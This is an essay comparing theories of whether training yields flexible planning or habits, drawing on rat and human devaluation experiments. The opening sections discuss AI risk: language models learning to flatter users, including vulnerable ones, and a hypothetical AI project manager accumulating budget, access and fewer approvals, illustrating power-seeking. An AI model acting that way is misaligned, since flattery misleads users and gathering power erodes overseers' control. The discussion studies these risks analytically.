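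Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a blind search finds instincts more easily than planning. They expect gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, to do the same, adopting whatever most easily improves behaviour right away. In their example, training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired something like an impulse to flatter, even with users at risk of psychosis. For much the same reason, Drexler worries about systems that please people too well.

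The squirrel example doesn't show how an AI could become a dangerous planner, since squirrels have hoarded nuts for a very long time without becoming one. For that step, the argument uses humans as its example. Our ancestors couldn't understand nutrition, so they evolved a taste for sugar, which at the time came with nourishing food. When humans became clever enough to invent new foods, they kept the taste and made sweets that harm them. In the same way, an AI might first acquire a jumble of shallow drives, then learn to plan, and use its planning to satisfy them.

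This reply succeeds only if training goes on to produce planning and the early drives survive as goals that the planner serves. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that "wantlike" behaviour is integral to steering the world successfully, but they count the behaviour of amoebas and thermostats as wantlike. A thermostat turns on the heating without predicting anything, so a system could behave in a wantlike way and still consist entirely of fixed responses. They therefore need a separate argument that demanding tasks require planning. It is also uncertain whether the drives would survive. Developers can notice flattery and train against it, although they may only teach the model to flatter less obviously. The reply also requires the surviving drives to conflict with human interests badly enough to matter. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is likely because what developers want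 and the things that merely accompany it look the same in the training data, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation.

### Whether heuristics could be enough

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give two answers to the view that heuristics would make advanced AI safer. The first is that a network trained by a model-free method may still plan internally. They think any system worth calling artificial general intelligence could plan, because planning is so flexible. This may be right, but it is a reason to reject the habit view, and doesn't show that heuristics themselves are dangerous.

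Their second answer is that even if the system can't plan at all, training still selects heuristics for their usefulness. Gaining power is often useful, so some of these heuristics may be ways of gaining it. For example, if an AI that manages a company's projects has often done better after getting a larger budget, wider access to computers or fewer required approvals, it could learn to ask for these whenever a project is in difficulty. It would then accumulate influence across many projects without ever having reasoned that influence is useful.

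Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung support this answer with a theorem by Turner and colleagues that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. In a small example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places and stay in whichever it prefers. If we assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states in every possible order, shutting down is best in two of the six cases and entering the room is best in four. In this sense, most reward functions favour the room, because it contains more options.

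In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such counting helps much in predicting what an agent will do. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do if they were shuffled may be irrelevant. He also shows that the count depends on how we describe the options. If we replace the shutdown state in the example with three harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep, the best final state will be one of these in three cases out of five. Most reward functions then favour counting sheep, though nothing important has changed.

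The theorem fits a system run by heuristics especially poorly, because it concerns optimal behaviour. A heuristic reflects what earned reward in training, so the second answer requires training tasks in which gaining power was possible and was rewarded. That seems realistic for AI systems that do long projects with real tools. The second answer also requires the heuristics to keep working as the stakes rise. The project manager's rule might get it a bigger budget, but taking control of a company against its owners' wishes would involve opposition and circumstances it had never met. Either the heuristics would have to generalise well beyond training, or many small gains would have to add up before anyone objected.

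Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that humans may be an example of learned heuristics leading to power-seeking, since many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Thorstad thinks most people find world domination unappealing. Neither offers data. Humans can also plan, so even a person seizing power would be weak evidence of what heuristics can do alone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems run by heuristics may be less prone to extreme forms of power-seeking, and say that researchers have yet to test this in complex environments.

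## The case that the environment decides

An animal or a network may pursue outcomes flexibly only where its surroundings make flexibility worthwhile, and rely on fixed responses everywhere else. If so, neither kind of control is the default, and the main question is which surroundings produce each.

An influential version of this idea in biology is the environmental complexity thesis. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith states it in *Naturalism and teleology*, the first chapter of a 1996 book: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity." Complexity here means variation that matters to the organism. An animal can manage with one stereotyped response, such as always approaching light, as long as light reliably goes with something good for it. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, gives the example of moths, for which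 light became less reliable when humans introduced candles.

Spurrett adds that complexity leads to cognition only if the benefit of the better behaviour outweighs the burden of the machinery behind it, and if evolution can reach that machinery from what the animal's ancestors had. Hubinger and colleagues similarly questioned whether training can reach learned search.

### Why variation is not enough

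Changing conditions reward flexible behaviour only if the animal can tell which condition it is in. Suppose food is in the north patch on 70 per cent of days and in the south patch on the rest. If a scent indicates the correct patch only 65 per cent of the time, whether the food is north or south, an animal that follows the scent will eat less often than one that always goes north.

*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a small jelly that hunts plankton by swimming towards the light they emit. This is useful because the plankton move around and their light shows where they are. Other animals deal with variation by ignoring it. A poisonous animal is protected whether or not a predator is near, though it has to maintain the poison all the time.

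A simulation in *Animal Foraging and the Evolution of Goal-Directed Cognition* (Hills, 2006) shows the same dependence on signals. The simulated foragers had three genes, which set how sharply they turned when on food, how sharply they turned when off it, and how long they took to switch between the two. Where food lay in patches, they evolved to search closely around each find and then move on in straighter lines. No such strategy evolved where one piece of food gave no information about the next, even though the foragers still had to search for food.

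Hills argues from similarities in brain chemistry that goal-directed thinking grew out of this kind of search. The simulation doesn't show this, because three numbers were enough to produce a good searcher, and none of them represents food as something to be obtained.

Learners also need informative feedback about their actions. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, distinguish "kind" environments, where feedback is prompt and complete, from "wicked" ones, where it is late, partial or misleading. In a wicked environment, a learner can settle on a false belief and keep it no matter how much the environment varies.

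### Hidden and misleading signals

Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, developed the thesis in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). He starts with detection systems, in which a single cue triggers a single behaviour. For example, a cockroach runs when hair cells on its head respond to a gust of air. This works because enough of these gusts come from predators. Sterelny calls an environment transparent when cues that are easy to sense correspond reliably to what matters to the animal.

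In opaque environments, single cues are unreliable, often because prey hide and predators disguise themselves. An animal can cope by combining several cues, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. It may also have more than one possible response to what it detects, which he calls response breadth. An animal with both can have a decoupled representation, a lasting internal state that draws on several sources of information and helps to guide several behaviours. For instance, a deer could combine sound, smell and movement into an estimate of where a wolf is, then use that estimate to decide whether to flee, hide or go on feeding.

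This argument explains the knowledge behind goal-directed action better than the desire. Sterelny thinks it doesn't extend to desires, because an animal's organs gain nothing by deceiving one another about whether it needs water. Spurrett replies that choosing between actions is complex even without deception. Drinking, feeding and resting differ in their returns, their risks and how long they take, so an animal benefits from a system that ranks them by its present needs and circumstances.

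Spurrett also argues that such rankings could have evolved before anything like belief, citing the fact that model-free reinforcement learning can find nearly optimal behaviour in some problems. If he is right, an animal or network can cope with a good deal of complexity without predicting outcomes. He warns against overstating this result, because researchers often give learning programs information that an animal would have to work out for itself. A program that learns chess, for example, normally receives the exact position and never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight.

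### What planning adds to a bundle of responses

The philosopher David Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) by describing how he planned a haircut one morning. He needed one and would have no other chance for two weeks, but the local barber would want to discuss philosophy, so he chose a barber in Camden. He decided to walk because the trains would be crowded, and picked his shoes accordingly. He asks what this kind of reasoning adds to a large set of responses, each of the form "in this condition, if you want that outcome, do this".

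Papineau, in *Human Minds*, imagines a primate with two such responses. When it is hungry, it shakes apple trees to bring down fruit, and when a predator threatens, it throws any apples within reach. One day a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground. The primate needs to shake a tree, but only hunger makes it do that. Its two responses contain all the information it needs, but it can't combine them.

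Natural selection could supply a third response, shaking trees when threatened, if the primate's ancestors had faced this situation often enough. An animal therefore doesn't need reasoning to handle a combination that keeps recurring. The benefit of reasoning depends on how many combinations might arise. An animal with ten ways of obtaining objects and ten uses for them might need a hundred responses to cover every pairing, while one that could combine facts would need only the twenty facts. But if only three pairings ever came up, three more responses would be enough.

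Papineau has found it hard to say exactly what separates the bundle from planning. *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition* (Papineau 2001) proposed that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have used before. In *Human Minds* he rejects a version of this because of ordinary Pavlovian conditioning. A dog that approaches food when hungry, and has learned that a bell precedes food, will approach when it hears the bell, even if neither the dog nor its ancestors ever gained anything by approaching a bell. The dog has combined two pieces of information without planning anything. Papineau tried several stricter definitions and concluded that some animal behaviour satisfied each of them.

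Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, has a similar worry about Sterelny's response breadth. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, prepare to fight or merely become more alert, and Sterelny treats this range of responses as a sign of decoupling. But Papineau points out that the monkey may register "eagle close" and "eagle far away" separately, with a fixed response to each. He suggests looking instead for a representation that guides different behaviours when the animal wants different things. For example, an animal might see a tree and shelter under it when hot, but climb it for fruit when hungry.

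This criterion is close to outcome devaluation, but Papineau and Sterelny both think a rat could pass a devaluation test without reasoning. If it had a separate drive for each kind of food, each learned response could depend on its own drive. Papineau suspects most of a rat's causal knowledge consists of such drive-dependent inclinations. If so, knowing that the lever brings food would help the rat only to press the lever when hungry.

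So neither varied behaviour nor passing a devaluation test would show that an environment had produced the kind of planning the apple-shaking primate lacks. Treating varied behaviour as evidence of such planning is a common mistake, according to *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, because simpler mechanisms can often explain flexible behaviour.

### Training environments

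Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, makes a related argument about machine learning. For Ngo, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) must cope with tasks very different from those in its training. He asks how much better an AGI would score in a given training environment than a narrower system, and whether training could produce one through small changes to the weights that each improve the score. An AGI might achieve the best possible score even though every small improvement leads towards a set of specialised tricks.

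Ngo contrasts the easy paths hypothesis, that training in many environments would produce general intelligence, with the hard paths hypothesis, that training in few would. He takes hard paths seriously because AI researchers have often overestimated how much general intelligence a task requires. For example, programs mastered chess, Go and StarCraft with skills that were useless elsewhere. The fact that humans evolved general intelligence is weak evidence for easy paths, since only creatures whose environment produced it could ask the question.

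To get around this, Ngo imagines giving other species as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years while their bodies stay the same. He expects most species would never manage advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws, because many are too solitary to benefit much from language and many couldn't use complex tools. But he admits that the answer for close relatives such as chimpanzees would be tied to the answer for humans.

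One commenter objected that environments were not what held AI back, because researchers already had plenty that their programs couldn't master, including some Atari games. Ngo replied that he was mainly concerned with the coming decades, when computing power and algorithms would be much better. But he agreed that GPT-3, a language model that learned by predicting text, was evidence that the choice of environment mattered less than he had thought. Later systems are far more general, which is further evidence against hard paths.

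In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo says that a system can memorise heuristics in a narrow domain but needs something more if it faces long tasks, a wide range of environments or little data. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* puts memorising patterns and general intelligence on a continuous spectrum. He thinks a system has to start understanding real-world patterns to memorise more and more of them, and so gradually builds a model of the world.

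If ordinary text is a rich enough environment to produce world models, developers don't need to design a special environment. The environment would still determine whether a world model forms, but for large language models the prediction would be nearly the same as that of people who expect world models by default. Ngo's argument about general intelligence doesn't settle whether a language model with a world model would use that knowledge to pursue outcomes.

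### Can the thesis be wrong?

An environment is complex only relative to what an organism can sense and do. Desmond's *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity* gives the example of iron, which almost every living thing needs. Small fluctuations in iron don't favour one wolf over another, because wolves cope with them easily, but they may matter to some microbes. For the same reason, nobody can rank training environments by complexity without specifying the system's inputs and possible actions. A robot that has to recognise and move chess pieces faces a harder problem than a program that receives the position.

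Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, doubt that environmental complexity is the best explanation of how animal bodies first became organised for sensing and acting. Coombs and Trestman compared 35 traits across 17 animal lineages and found complex brains and cognition only in vertebrates, arthropods, and the molluscs that include octopuses. Since many other lineages have lived in the same seas, complex surroundings can't be the whole explanation. Godfrey-Smith, in *Complexity revisited*, still sees value in his thesis but regrets having tied it to the view that organisms are explained by their environments.

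Organisms also change their surroundings. Lyon and Keijzer describe cognition as a way of navigating a niche that the organism partly creates. Human children, for example, grow up among tools, stories and theories that earlier generations made, so a complex environment can be a result of cognition as well as a cause. Similarly, when several artificial agents train together, each one changes the others' environment as it learns.

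The most serious risk is that the thesis can explain any trait after the fact. Desmond lists traits that biologists have explained as adaptations to a varying environment, including movement, sex, cannibalism, cooperation and brains. He argues that every adaptation is an adaptation to some pattern of variation. Even a wolf adapted to "mountains" is adapted to a particular pattern of altitude, vegetation and prey. So explaining a trait by environmental variation is informative only if the explanation specifies the pattern.

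Lyon (2017), in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, proposes a way to do this for bacteria, using their genomes and signalling systems to pick out species likely to behave in complex ways. An experimenter can do something similar with rats by predicting that they will remain goal-directed if the lever's effect changes daily and a light shows which effect is in force. Making this prediction before a devaluation test allows the test to refute it, which is impossible if the experimenter calls the chamber complex only after seeing the result.

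### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to five points.

| Point | Flexible goal pursuit is the default | Habits and heuristics are the default | The environment decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Even one repeated task can favour a compact general procedure | Practice strengthens routines until they no longer depend on the outcome | Practice produces habit if the situation and the right response stay the same |
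| Contingency | Capable agents learn what their actions cause, because it helps across many tasks | Reward strengthens an action whether or not the agent knows what it causes | Agents learn what their actions cause where this changes and they can detect the change |
| Cost of planning | One general method is cheaper than storing an answer for every situation | A routine earns nearly as much reward for less computation | Planning develops where its benefits in that setting exceed its cost |
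| Variability | Enough variety makes stored responses fail | Variety mostly adds more heuristics | Variety favours flexibility only with usable signals |
| Machine training and biology | Both select for performance, so capable machines should come to plan as humans do | Both find simple responses first, and machines also lack the pressure to survive | The comparison holds only where inputs, possible actions and feedback are alike |

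A single result will rarely decide between these views. If rats ignore devaluation after months of practice, that supports the view that repetition produces habits, but an unchanging chamber would be expected to have the same effect. A more informative experiment would compare two groups of rats with equal practice and equal reward, one in a fixed arrangement and the other in one that changes in ways the rats can detect. If both groups became insensitive to the food's value, repetition would look more important than the environment. If this happened only in the fixed arrangement, the difference between the groups would be due to the environment.

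## Does long practice turn goal-directed action into habit?

The usual view is that a rat's lever press is sensitive to outcome devaluation after moderate training, and that hundreds more rewarded presses make it insensitive.

de Wit and colleagues credit the first demonstration to Dickinson's group in Cambridge. Adams and Dickinson had shown in 1981 that lever pressing could depend on the value of the food, and Adams followed this up in 1982 by looking at what made that dependence vary. Later researchers needed surprisingly little training to produce a habit. Bouton reports that he and Thrailkill did it in 2015 with about 360 rewarded presses. Under his laboratory's usual reward rule, food becomes available every 30 seconds on average, so a rat could earn 360 pellets in little more than three hours.

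Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, found a similar change in mice. The mice learned to press two levers for two different rewards and kept practising long after they had mastered the task. When the experimenters then devalued one of the rewards, the mice did not adjust the extensively practised response.

However, long training gives a rat many more pellets to eat while hungry, as well as more practice at pressing, and the extra pellets could fix its idea of how good pellets are. Experimenters have separated these two effects by changing the rats' hunger instead of the food. As with the thirsty rats that Heyes and Dickinson describe, such a change affects pressing only if the rat has already eaten the pellets in its new state. After moderate training, rats that had eaten pellets while less hungry pressed less. After long training, this experience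 made no difference, which looked like habit. But a second experiment showed that the cause was the extra pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not the extra pressing. In a third experiment, overtrained rats ate more pellets while less hungry, and their pressing then fell. These rats had apparently been pressing for the food all along, and only needed more experience to learn that it had become less appealing.

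A lever press doesn't always begin as a goal-directed action. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats learned to press a lever for food and were later given their fill of that food. They then pressed less if they had completed 16 training sessions, but not if they had completed only 2 or 8. Two sessions can hardly have produced a habit, so these rats probably hadn't yet learned which food the lever produced. An experiment that compares only two amounts of training can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which two it compares.

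### Separate circuits for action and habit

Some of the best evidence that practice changes the kind of control, and not just the strength of the response, comes from brain studies. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that helps to select and control actions. Bouton's review describes a shift in control with training, from the dorsomedial striatum, the upper part nearer the midline, to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper part nearer the side. Control also shifts from the prelimbic area of the rat's prefrontal cortex to the neighbouring infralimbic area.

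Researchers can test whether both systems remain after long practice by disabling one of them. Bouton cites experiments by Coutureau and Killcross, and by Yin, Knowlton and Balleine, in which suppressing the habit circuits restored goal-directed control, so that the rat's pressing again depended on the food's value. The rat's knowledge of the outcome must have survived outside those circuits. If practice had replaced it with a link between the chamber and the press, suppressing the circuits should have weakened the pressing without making it depend on the food's value.

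In an experiment by Shipman and colleagues, also from Bouton's laboratory, each rat practised one response extensively in one chamber and, towards the end of that training, learned a second response in another chamber. One response was a lever press and the other a chain pull. Both were goal-directed, since the rats cut back on both when the experimenters devalued the food. Drugs that silenced the prelimbic cortex reduced only the moderately practised response, while silencing the infralimbic cortex reduced only the extensively practised one. The infralimbic cortex therefore seems to matter for any response with a long history of practice, and its involvement doesn't prove that the response is a habit.

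de Wit and colleagues describe a similar division in people. In a task where participants had to stop responding for outcomes that had lost their value, those with stronger connections between the caudate and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did better. Those with stronger connections between the posterior putamen and the premotor cortex did worse. The caudate and putamen are both parts of the striatum. These correlations fit the idea of two systems, but they compare people with one another and can't show what practice did to any of them.

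### Rats that practise for months and still act for the outcome

Practising a sequence of movements makes it smoother and faster, but does not necessarily make it a habit. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater (2019) trained rats on an action sequence for either 20 or 60 days and then devalued the reward. On a global measure of behaviour, the two groups were equally goal-directed, so the sequence as a whole still depended on the reward's value after 40 extra days of training. Such a measure could miss changes in how the rats carried out individual steps.

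*Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports that extra practice did not make rats perform a five-step sequence habitually. Twelve rats continued with one session a day while another twelve had two a day for ten days. Still trying to produce a habit, the researchers then changed the task for some of the rats and punished incorrect sequences. Disabling the dorsomedial striatum made rats learn the sequence faster, while disabling the dorsolateral striatum slowed them down. The dorsolateral striatum may therefore help rats build fluent sequences whether or not these are habits.

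In people, more fluent movement may even go with weaker habits. *Two facets of automaticity* reports that people whose movements had become more automatic, as measured by speed and consistent timing, were less likely to keep responding for an outcome that had lost its value. The researchers found the same relationship in a second, preregistered study, for which they had published their predictions and analysis plan in advance. A skilled typist, for example, may find the keys without thinking but still stop at once when the document is no longer needed.

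Some rats have remained goal-directed through much longer training than the 360 rewarded presses that produced habit in Thrailkill and Bouton's experiment. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that pressed a lever for alcohol. After 50 training sessions, and again after at least 100, they pressed less if they had just drunk alcohol than if they had just drunk sucrose. For the group as a whole, this difference did not change significantly between the two tests, although it grew in some rats and shrank in others. Alcohol can also make rats sluggish, which could reduce their pressing even if it were habitual, so a test with food would be more convincing.

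Long practice doesn't reliably produce habit, even in the species and task that gave rise to the idea. Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats' responses remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. In Bouton's laboratory, rats that could not predict when they would earn food were still goal-directed after 66 sessions.

### Attempts to create habits in people

For years the main evidence that practice makes people's actions habitual came from one experiment by Tricomi and colleagues (2009). Volunteers learned to press keys for two snacks when abstract pictures appeared on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. In the test that followed, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

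Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments, expecting longer training to make actions more habitual. In one, 74 students at Cambridge learned to avoid mild electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the student could prevent by pressing a left foot pedal within three-quarters of a second. A rectangle on the right went with the right wrist and pedal. One group had two training trials with each signal, and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student that no more shocks would reach it. Students with more training were no more likely to keep pressing the now useless pedal for that wrist.

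Thirty-three trials is little practice compared with what a rat gets, so a null result from this task alone would be weak evidence. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* also reported no effect of giving people five times as many avoidance trials in a single session, but the researchers suspected that one session was too short. But two of the five experiments by de Wit and colleagues used the original study's snack task and training periods, and they also found no effect. De Wit's team aimed for at least 24 people in each group, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of the original one.

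Two later attempts to repeat the snack experiment also found no effect of extra training. Pool and colleagues ran it at several sites. Gera and colleagues (2023) ran it in a brain scanner, as the original researchers had, in case the stress of being scanned had encouraged habit. But in both studies, most participants barely changed their responses after eating their fill. The researchers proposed that one day of training had already made these people's key presses habitual, in which case two more days would have little further effect.

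Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) doubt this explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*. They think many of the participants who seemed habitual still wanted the snack. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned, and they might have wanted to save it for later or preferred pressing keys to doing nothing.

To remove these motives, they replaced the snacks with money. Participants learned which pictures and key presses earned each of two rewards and then learned that one of the rewards now meant losing money. The main analysis covered 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Both groups responded far less for the reward that had become a loss, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

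The researchers also divided the students into two clusters by how much they had adjusted. The less responsive cluster contained 24 of the 55 students with one day of training, but only 12 of the 52 with three. If one day had been enough to make most people habitual, both proportions should have been high. Longer training seems, if anything, to have helped students understand the task. Some students were also wrongly labelled less responsive, because they had rarely pressed before devaluation and never pressed for the devalued reward afterwards.

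In all three datasets, people whose ratings of the rewards' pleasantness showed weaker devaluation also tended to change their responses less. The correlations were modest, at 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data, 0.28 in Gera and colleagues' and 0.32 in the new experiment. Ratings are a rough measure of what somebody wants, so the true relationship may be stronger. On this evidence, failed devaluation probably explains some, but not all, of the persistent responding.

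Laboratory training may also be too unlike ordinary life to produce habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, in familiar places and with practice spread out. Laboratory volunteers usually practice in a few sessions close together, in an unfamiliar room. This could explain why three days were not enough, but it doesn't explain why rats can form habits in a few hours of lever pressing.

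### Habits that appear only under time pressure

In most of these tests, people had time to notice that an old response was no longer right and hold it back. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) limited that time. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes their experiment, in which participants learned to press one of four keys for each of four images. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials, just long enough to learn the pairings. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the images. When people had to respond quickly, those with more practice pressed the old key more often. When they had more than about 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

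Practice had therefore left a tendency that people could overrule given a moment, so a self-paced test would have missed it. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found a similar effect when people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with more practice were biased towards the more practised set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds. In *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning*, 31 people practised a 12-step finger sequence over two days. The experimenters occasionally left out a step, and with more practice people became more likely to make the missing movement anyway.

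These results support the idea that practice strengthens a link between a situation and a response. They are weaker evidence on whether people stop caring what the response achieves, because someone who presses the old key after a swap still wants to press the right one, and no outcome has lost its value.

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, compared the two kinds of test directly. Two groups of just under 30 people had the same training, 1,440 trials over six sessions. They chose whether an imaginary character should contact each of four organisations by phone or by bicycle. The right choice earned points and a picture of either people or a landscape. For one group, the experimenters then reversed the correct response for two of the organisations. The other group learned that the character was bored with one kind of picture, and that they should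 stop responding to the organisations linked to it. In both tests, people had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

People made the expected slips after the responses were reversed. With less than half a second to prepare, they responded correctly on about 89 per cent of trials where the correct response had stayed the same, but on only 64 per cent of trials where it had changed. They gave the old response about 28 percentage points less often when they had more than a second to prepare.

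In the devaluation test, by contrast, more time did not reduce errors. Even with the least time, people held back on about 83 per cent of the trials where they should have. Errors rose slightly with more time, mostly because two people appeared to be doing the opposite of what the instructions asked. Time pressure also made people reluctant to respond at all, including for the outcome they still wanted. After allowing for this, the researchers found fewer habit-like responses with more time, but the change was much smaller than in the other test.

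Neither group had a counterpart with little training, so the experiment can't show how much practice contributed to either pattern. It does show that the choice of test strongly affects how habitual people appear after the same training. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports no sign of habit on a contingency-based test after three days of practice. The researchers think the test was too insensitive to detect a habit, and they doubt that more practice would have helped, partly because people's response rates had levelled off after only three blocks of training.

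### Restoring goal-directed control

Bouton reviews several experiments from his own laboratory that are hard to reconcile with the idea that practice erases an animal's knowledge of what its action achieves. Perez and Dickinson assume such erasure in a recent mathematical model of habit. If it occurred, the animal would have to relearn what the action achieves before the action could become goal-directed again.

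In one experiment, rats pressed a lever for either grain or sucrose pellets until pressing became a habit. Half of them then had a single session in which the lever unexpectedly produced the other kind of pellet. When the experimenters later made the original food unpleasant, these rats pressed less, while the others kept pressing. In another experiment, the rats unexpectedly got a different kind of pellet in their home cages, away from the lever. They spent half an hour eating it shortly before the test, and that alone made their pressing sensitive to the value of the food the lever had produced.

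In that second experiment, the rats had already learned to dislike the food they used to earn, and the test delivered no food. They had no chance to relearn what the lever produced, so they must have known it throughout. The pre-feeding can't have worked just by filling them up, because the unpaired group had also eaten beforehand.

Unexpected food also explains why Shipman and colleagues' rats remained goal-directed after extensive practice. Trask and colleagues found that the practised response did become a habit if the rats learned no second response, or learned it only after practice on the first had ended. They could undo the habit by giving the rats free pellets in a second chamber between the last practice sessions in the first.

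A change of surroundings can have the same effect as a surprise. Steinfeld and Bouton used chambers that looked, smelled and felt different, and taught the rats to dislike the food in every chamber used in the later tests. The table shows whether the rats' pressing depended on the food's value in each chamber.

| Where the rats practised | Where the test took place | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
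|---|---|---|
| Extensively in A | A | No |
| Extensively in A | C, a new chamber | Yes |
| Briefly in A, then extensively in B | B | No |
| Briefly in A, then extensively in B | A | Yes |
| Briefly in A, then extensively in B | C, a new chamber | Yes |

Before the test, the experimenters had also taken the rats in the first two rows to another chamber and left pressing unrewarded there until it died out, but this makes little difference to the pattern. Pressing was habitual only in the chamber where the rats had practised extensively, and it was goal-directed in a new chamber even though they had never earned food there.

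Bouton compares this to extinction, in which an animal stops responding because reward has stopped. An extinguished response often returns in a new place, which shows that the animal suppressed its original learning rather than forgetting it. He thinks habit suppresses goal-directed control similarly, and that the suppression is tied to the place where the habit formed. That link to place would be useful, because a routine that works in one place may not work in another, and goal-directed action lets the animal find out what is available there.

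He also suggests that de Wit and colleagues may have created habits in people, but that some feature of their procedure may then have made the behaviour goal-directed again. That is possible, but unless someone identifies the feature, researchers could explain away any failed experiment in the same way. An independent change that reliably brought the habit back would be much better evidence.

People may also lose some of their knowledge of outcomes as they practise. In Rafei and colleagues' devaluation group, participants correctly matched organisations to pictures 93 per cent of the time in the first session and 79 per cent in the seventh. Perhaps they attended to the points and ignored the pictures, or forgot the pairings over the days between sessions. But they still knew most of the pairings, and the erasure account requires a complete loss of this knowledge.

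### What repetition can do by itself

A rat that practises briefly in chamber A and extensively in chamber B later presses out of habit in B but for the food in A. Its history of practice is the same in both tests, so the amount of practice alone can't determine which kind of control an action is under, even in an animal that has formed a habit. Repetition most dependably makes a response faster and more ready to occur when the familiar situation returns. Whether that response then overrides the animal's current wants depends on how predictable the reward has been, whether the animal is in the setting where it practised, and, at least in people, how long there is to think.

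## How reinforcement schedules and action-outcome contingency affect control

Whether a rat presses for the food or out of habit also depends on the schedule, the rule that decides which presses pay.

On a ratio schedule, reward depends on the number of lever presses. On a random ratio of 20, each press has a one in 20 chance of producing a pellet, however long the rat has waited since its last press. On an interval schedule, the first press after a certain time earns the pellet, and earlier presses earn nothing. On a random interval of 30 seconds, a pellet becomes available after 30 seconds on average and stays available until the rat presses. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, compare a ratio schedule to foraging from a source that never runs low. An interval schedule is more like feeding on nectar, which builds up again over time after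 an animal uses it up.

If a rat makes B presses a minute and the mean interval is T minutes, the average number of pellets it earns a minute is

Random ratio of 20: B / 20

Random interval: 1 / (T + 1/B)

The interval formula adds two waits. After the rat collects a pellet, the next becomes available T minutes later on average, and the rat then takes about 1/B minutes to press and collect it.

| Presses a minute | Pellets a minute, random ratio of 20 | Pellets a minute, random interval of 30 seconds | Pellets per press on the interval schedule |
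|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.167 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.90 | 0.048 |

Pressing four times as fast earns four times as many pellets on the ratio schedule, but only about 14 per cent more on the interval schedule.

The contingency formula, ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action), does not capture this difference. Neither schedule delivers a pellet without a press, so P(outcome | no action) is 0 on both. For a rat that presses 40 times a minute, P(outcome | action) is 0.05 on the ratio schedule and 0.048 on the interval schedule, so ΔP is almost the same. But increasing its rate from 10 to 40 presses a minute earns the rat 1.5 extra pellets a minute on the ratio schedule and only 0.24 on the interval schedule.

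### The 1983 experiment and the rate-correlation theory

The first researchers to try outcome devaluation on lever-pressing rats, between 1974 and 1980, found no effect. Perez and Dickinson point out that they all used variable interval schedules, whereas Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule in their 1981 experiment, which did find an effect.

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio and interval schedules in 1983. They paired each rat on an interval schedule with one on a ratio schedule, set so that both rats' presses were equally likely to earn food. After the experimenters devalued the food, the ratio rats pressed less but the interval rats did not. In a second comparison they matched pellets per minute instead, and again only the ratio rats responded to devaluation. The interval rats pressed more slowly in that comparison, so each of their presses was more likely to earn a pellet,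 yet they behaved habitually. The ratio rats' sensitivity to devaluation therefore can't have come from getting more food per press or per minute. Other researchers have since found the same effect of schedule, including Gremel and Costa in mice.

Dickinson proposed an explanation in 1985, building on work by Baum. He suggested that an animal learns what its action achieves by noticing that it gets more reward when it acts more often. On this account, the stronger the correlation an animal experiences between how often it presses a lever and how often it is rewarded, the more goal-directed its pressing will be.

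Suppose a rat remembers four 20-second periods in which it made 0, 20, 0 and 20 presses and got 0, 1, 0 and 1 pellets. The correlation between presses and pellets is 1. Another rat made 9, 10, 11 and 10 presses and also got 0, 1, 0 and 1 pellets. Both rats made 40 presses and got 2 pellets, but the second rat's correlation is 0. It never varied its pressing enough to find out what pressing more or less would do. The theory can therefore explain why long practice on a single lever sometimes produces habit, because a practised rat presses at a steady rate. On an interval schedule, the correlation is weak from early on because even a rat that varies its pressing gets pellets at much the same rate.

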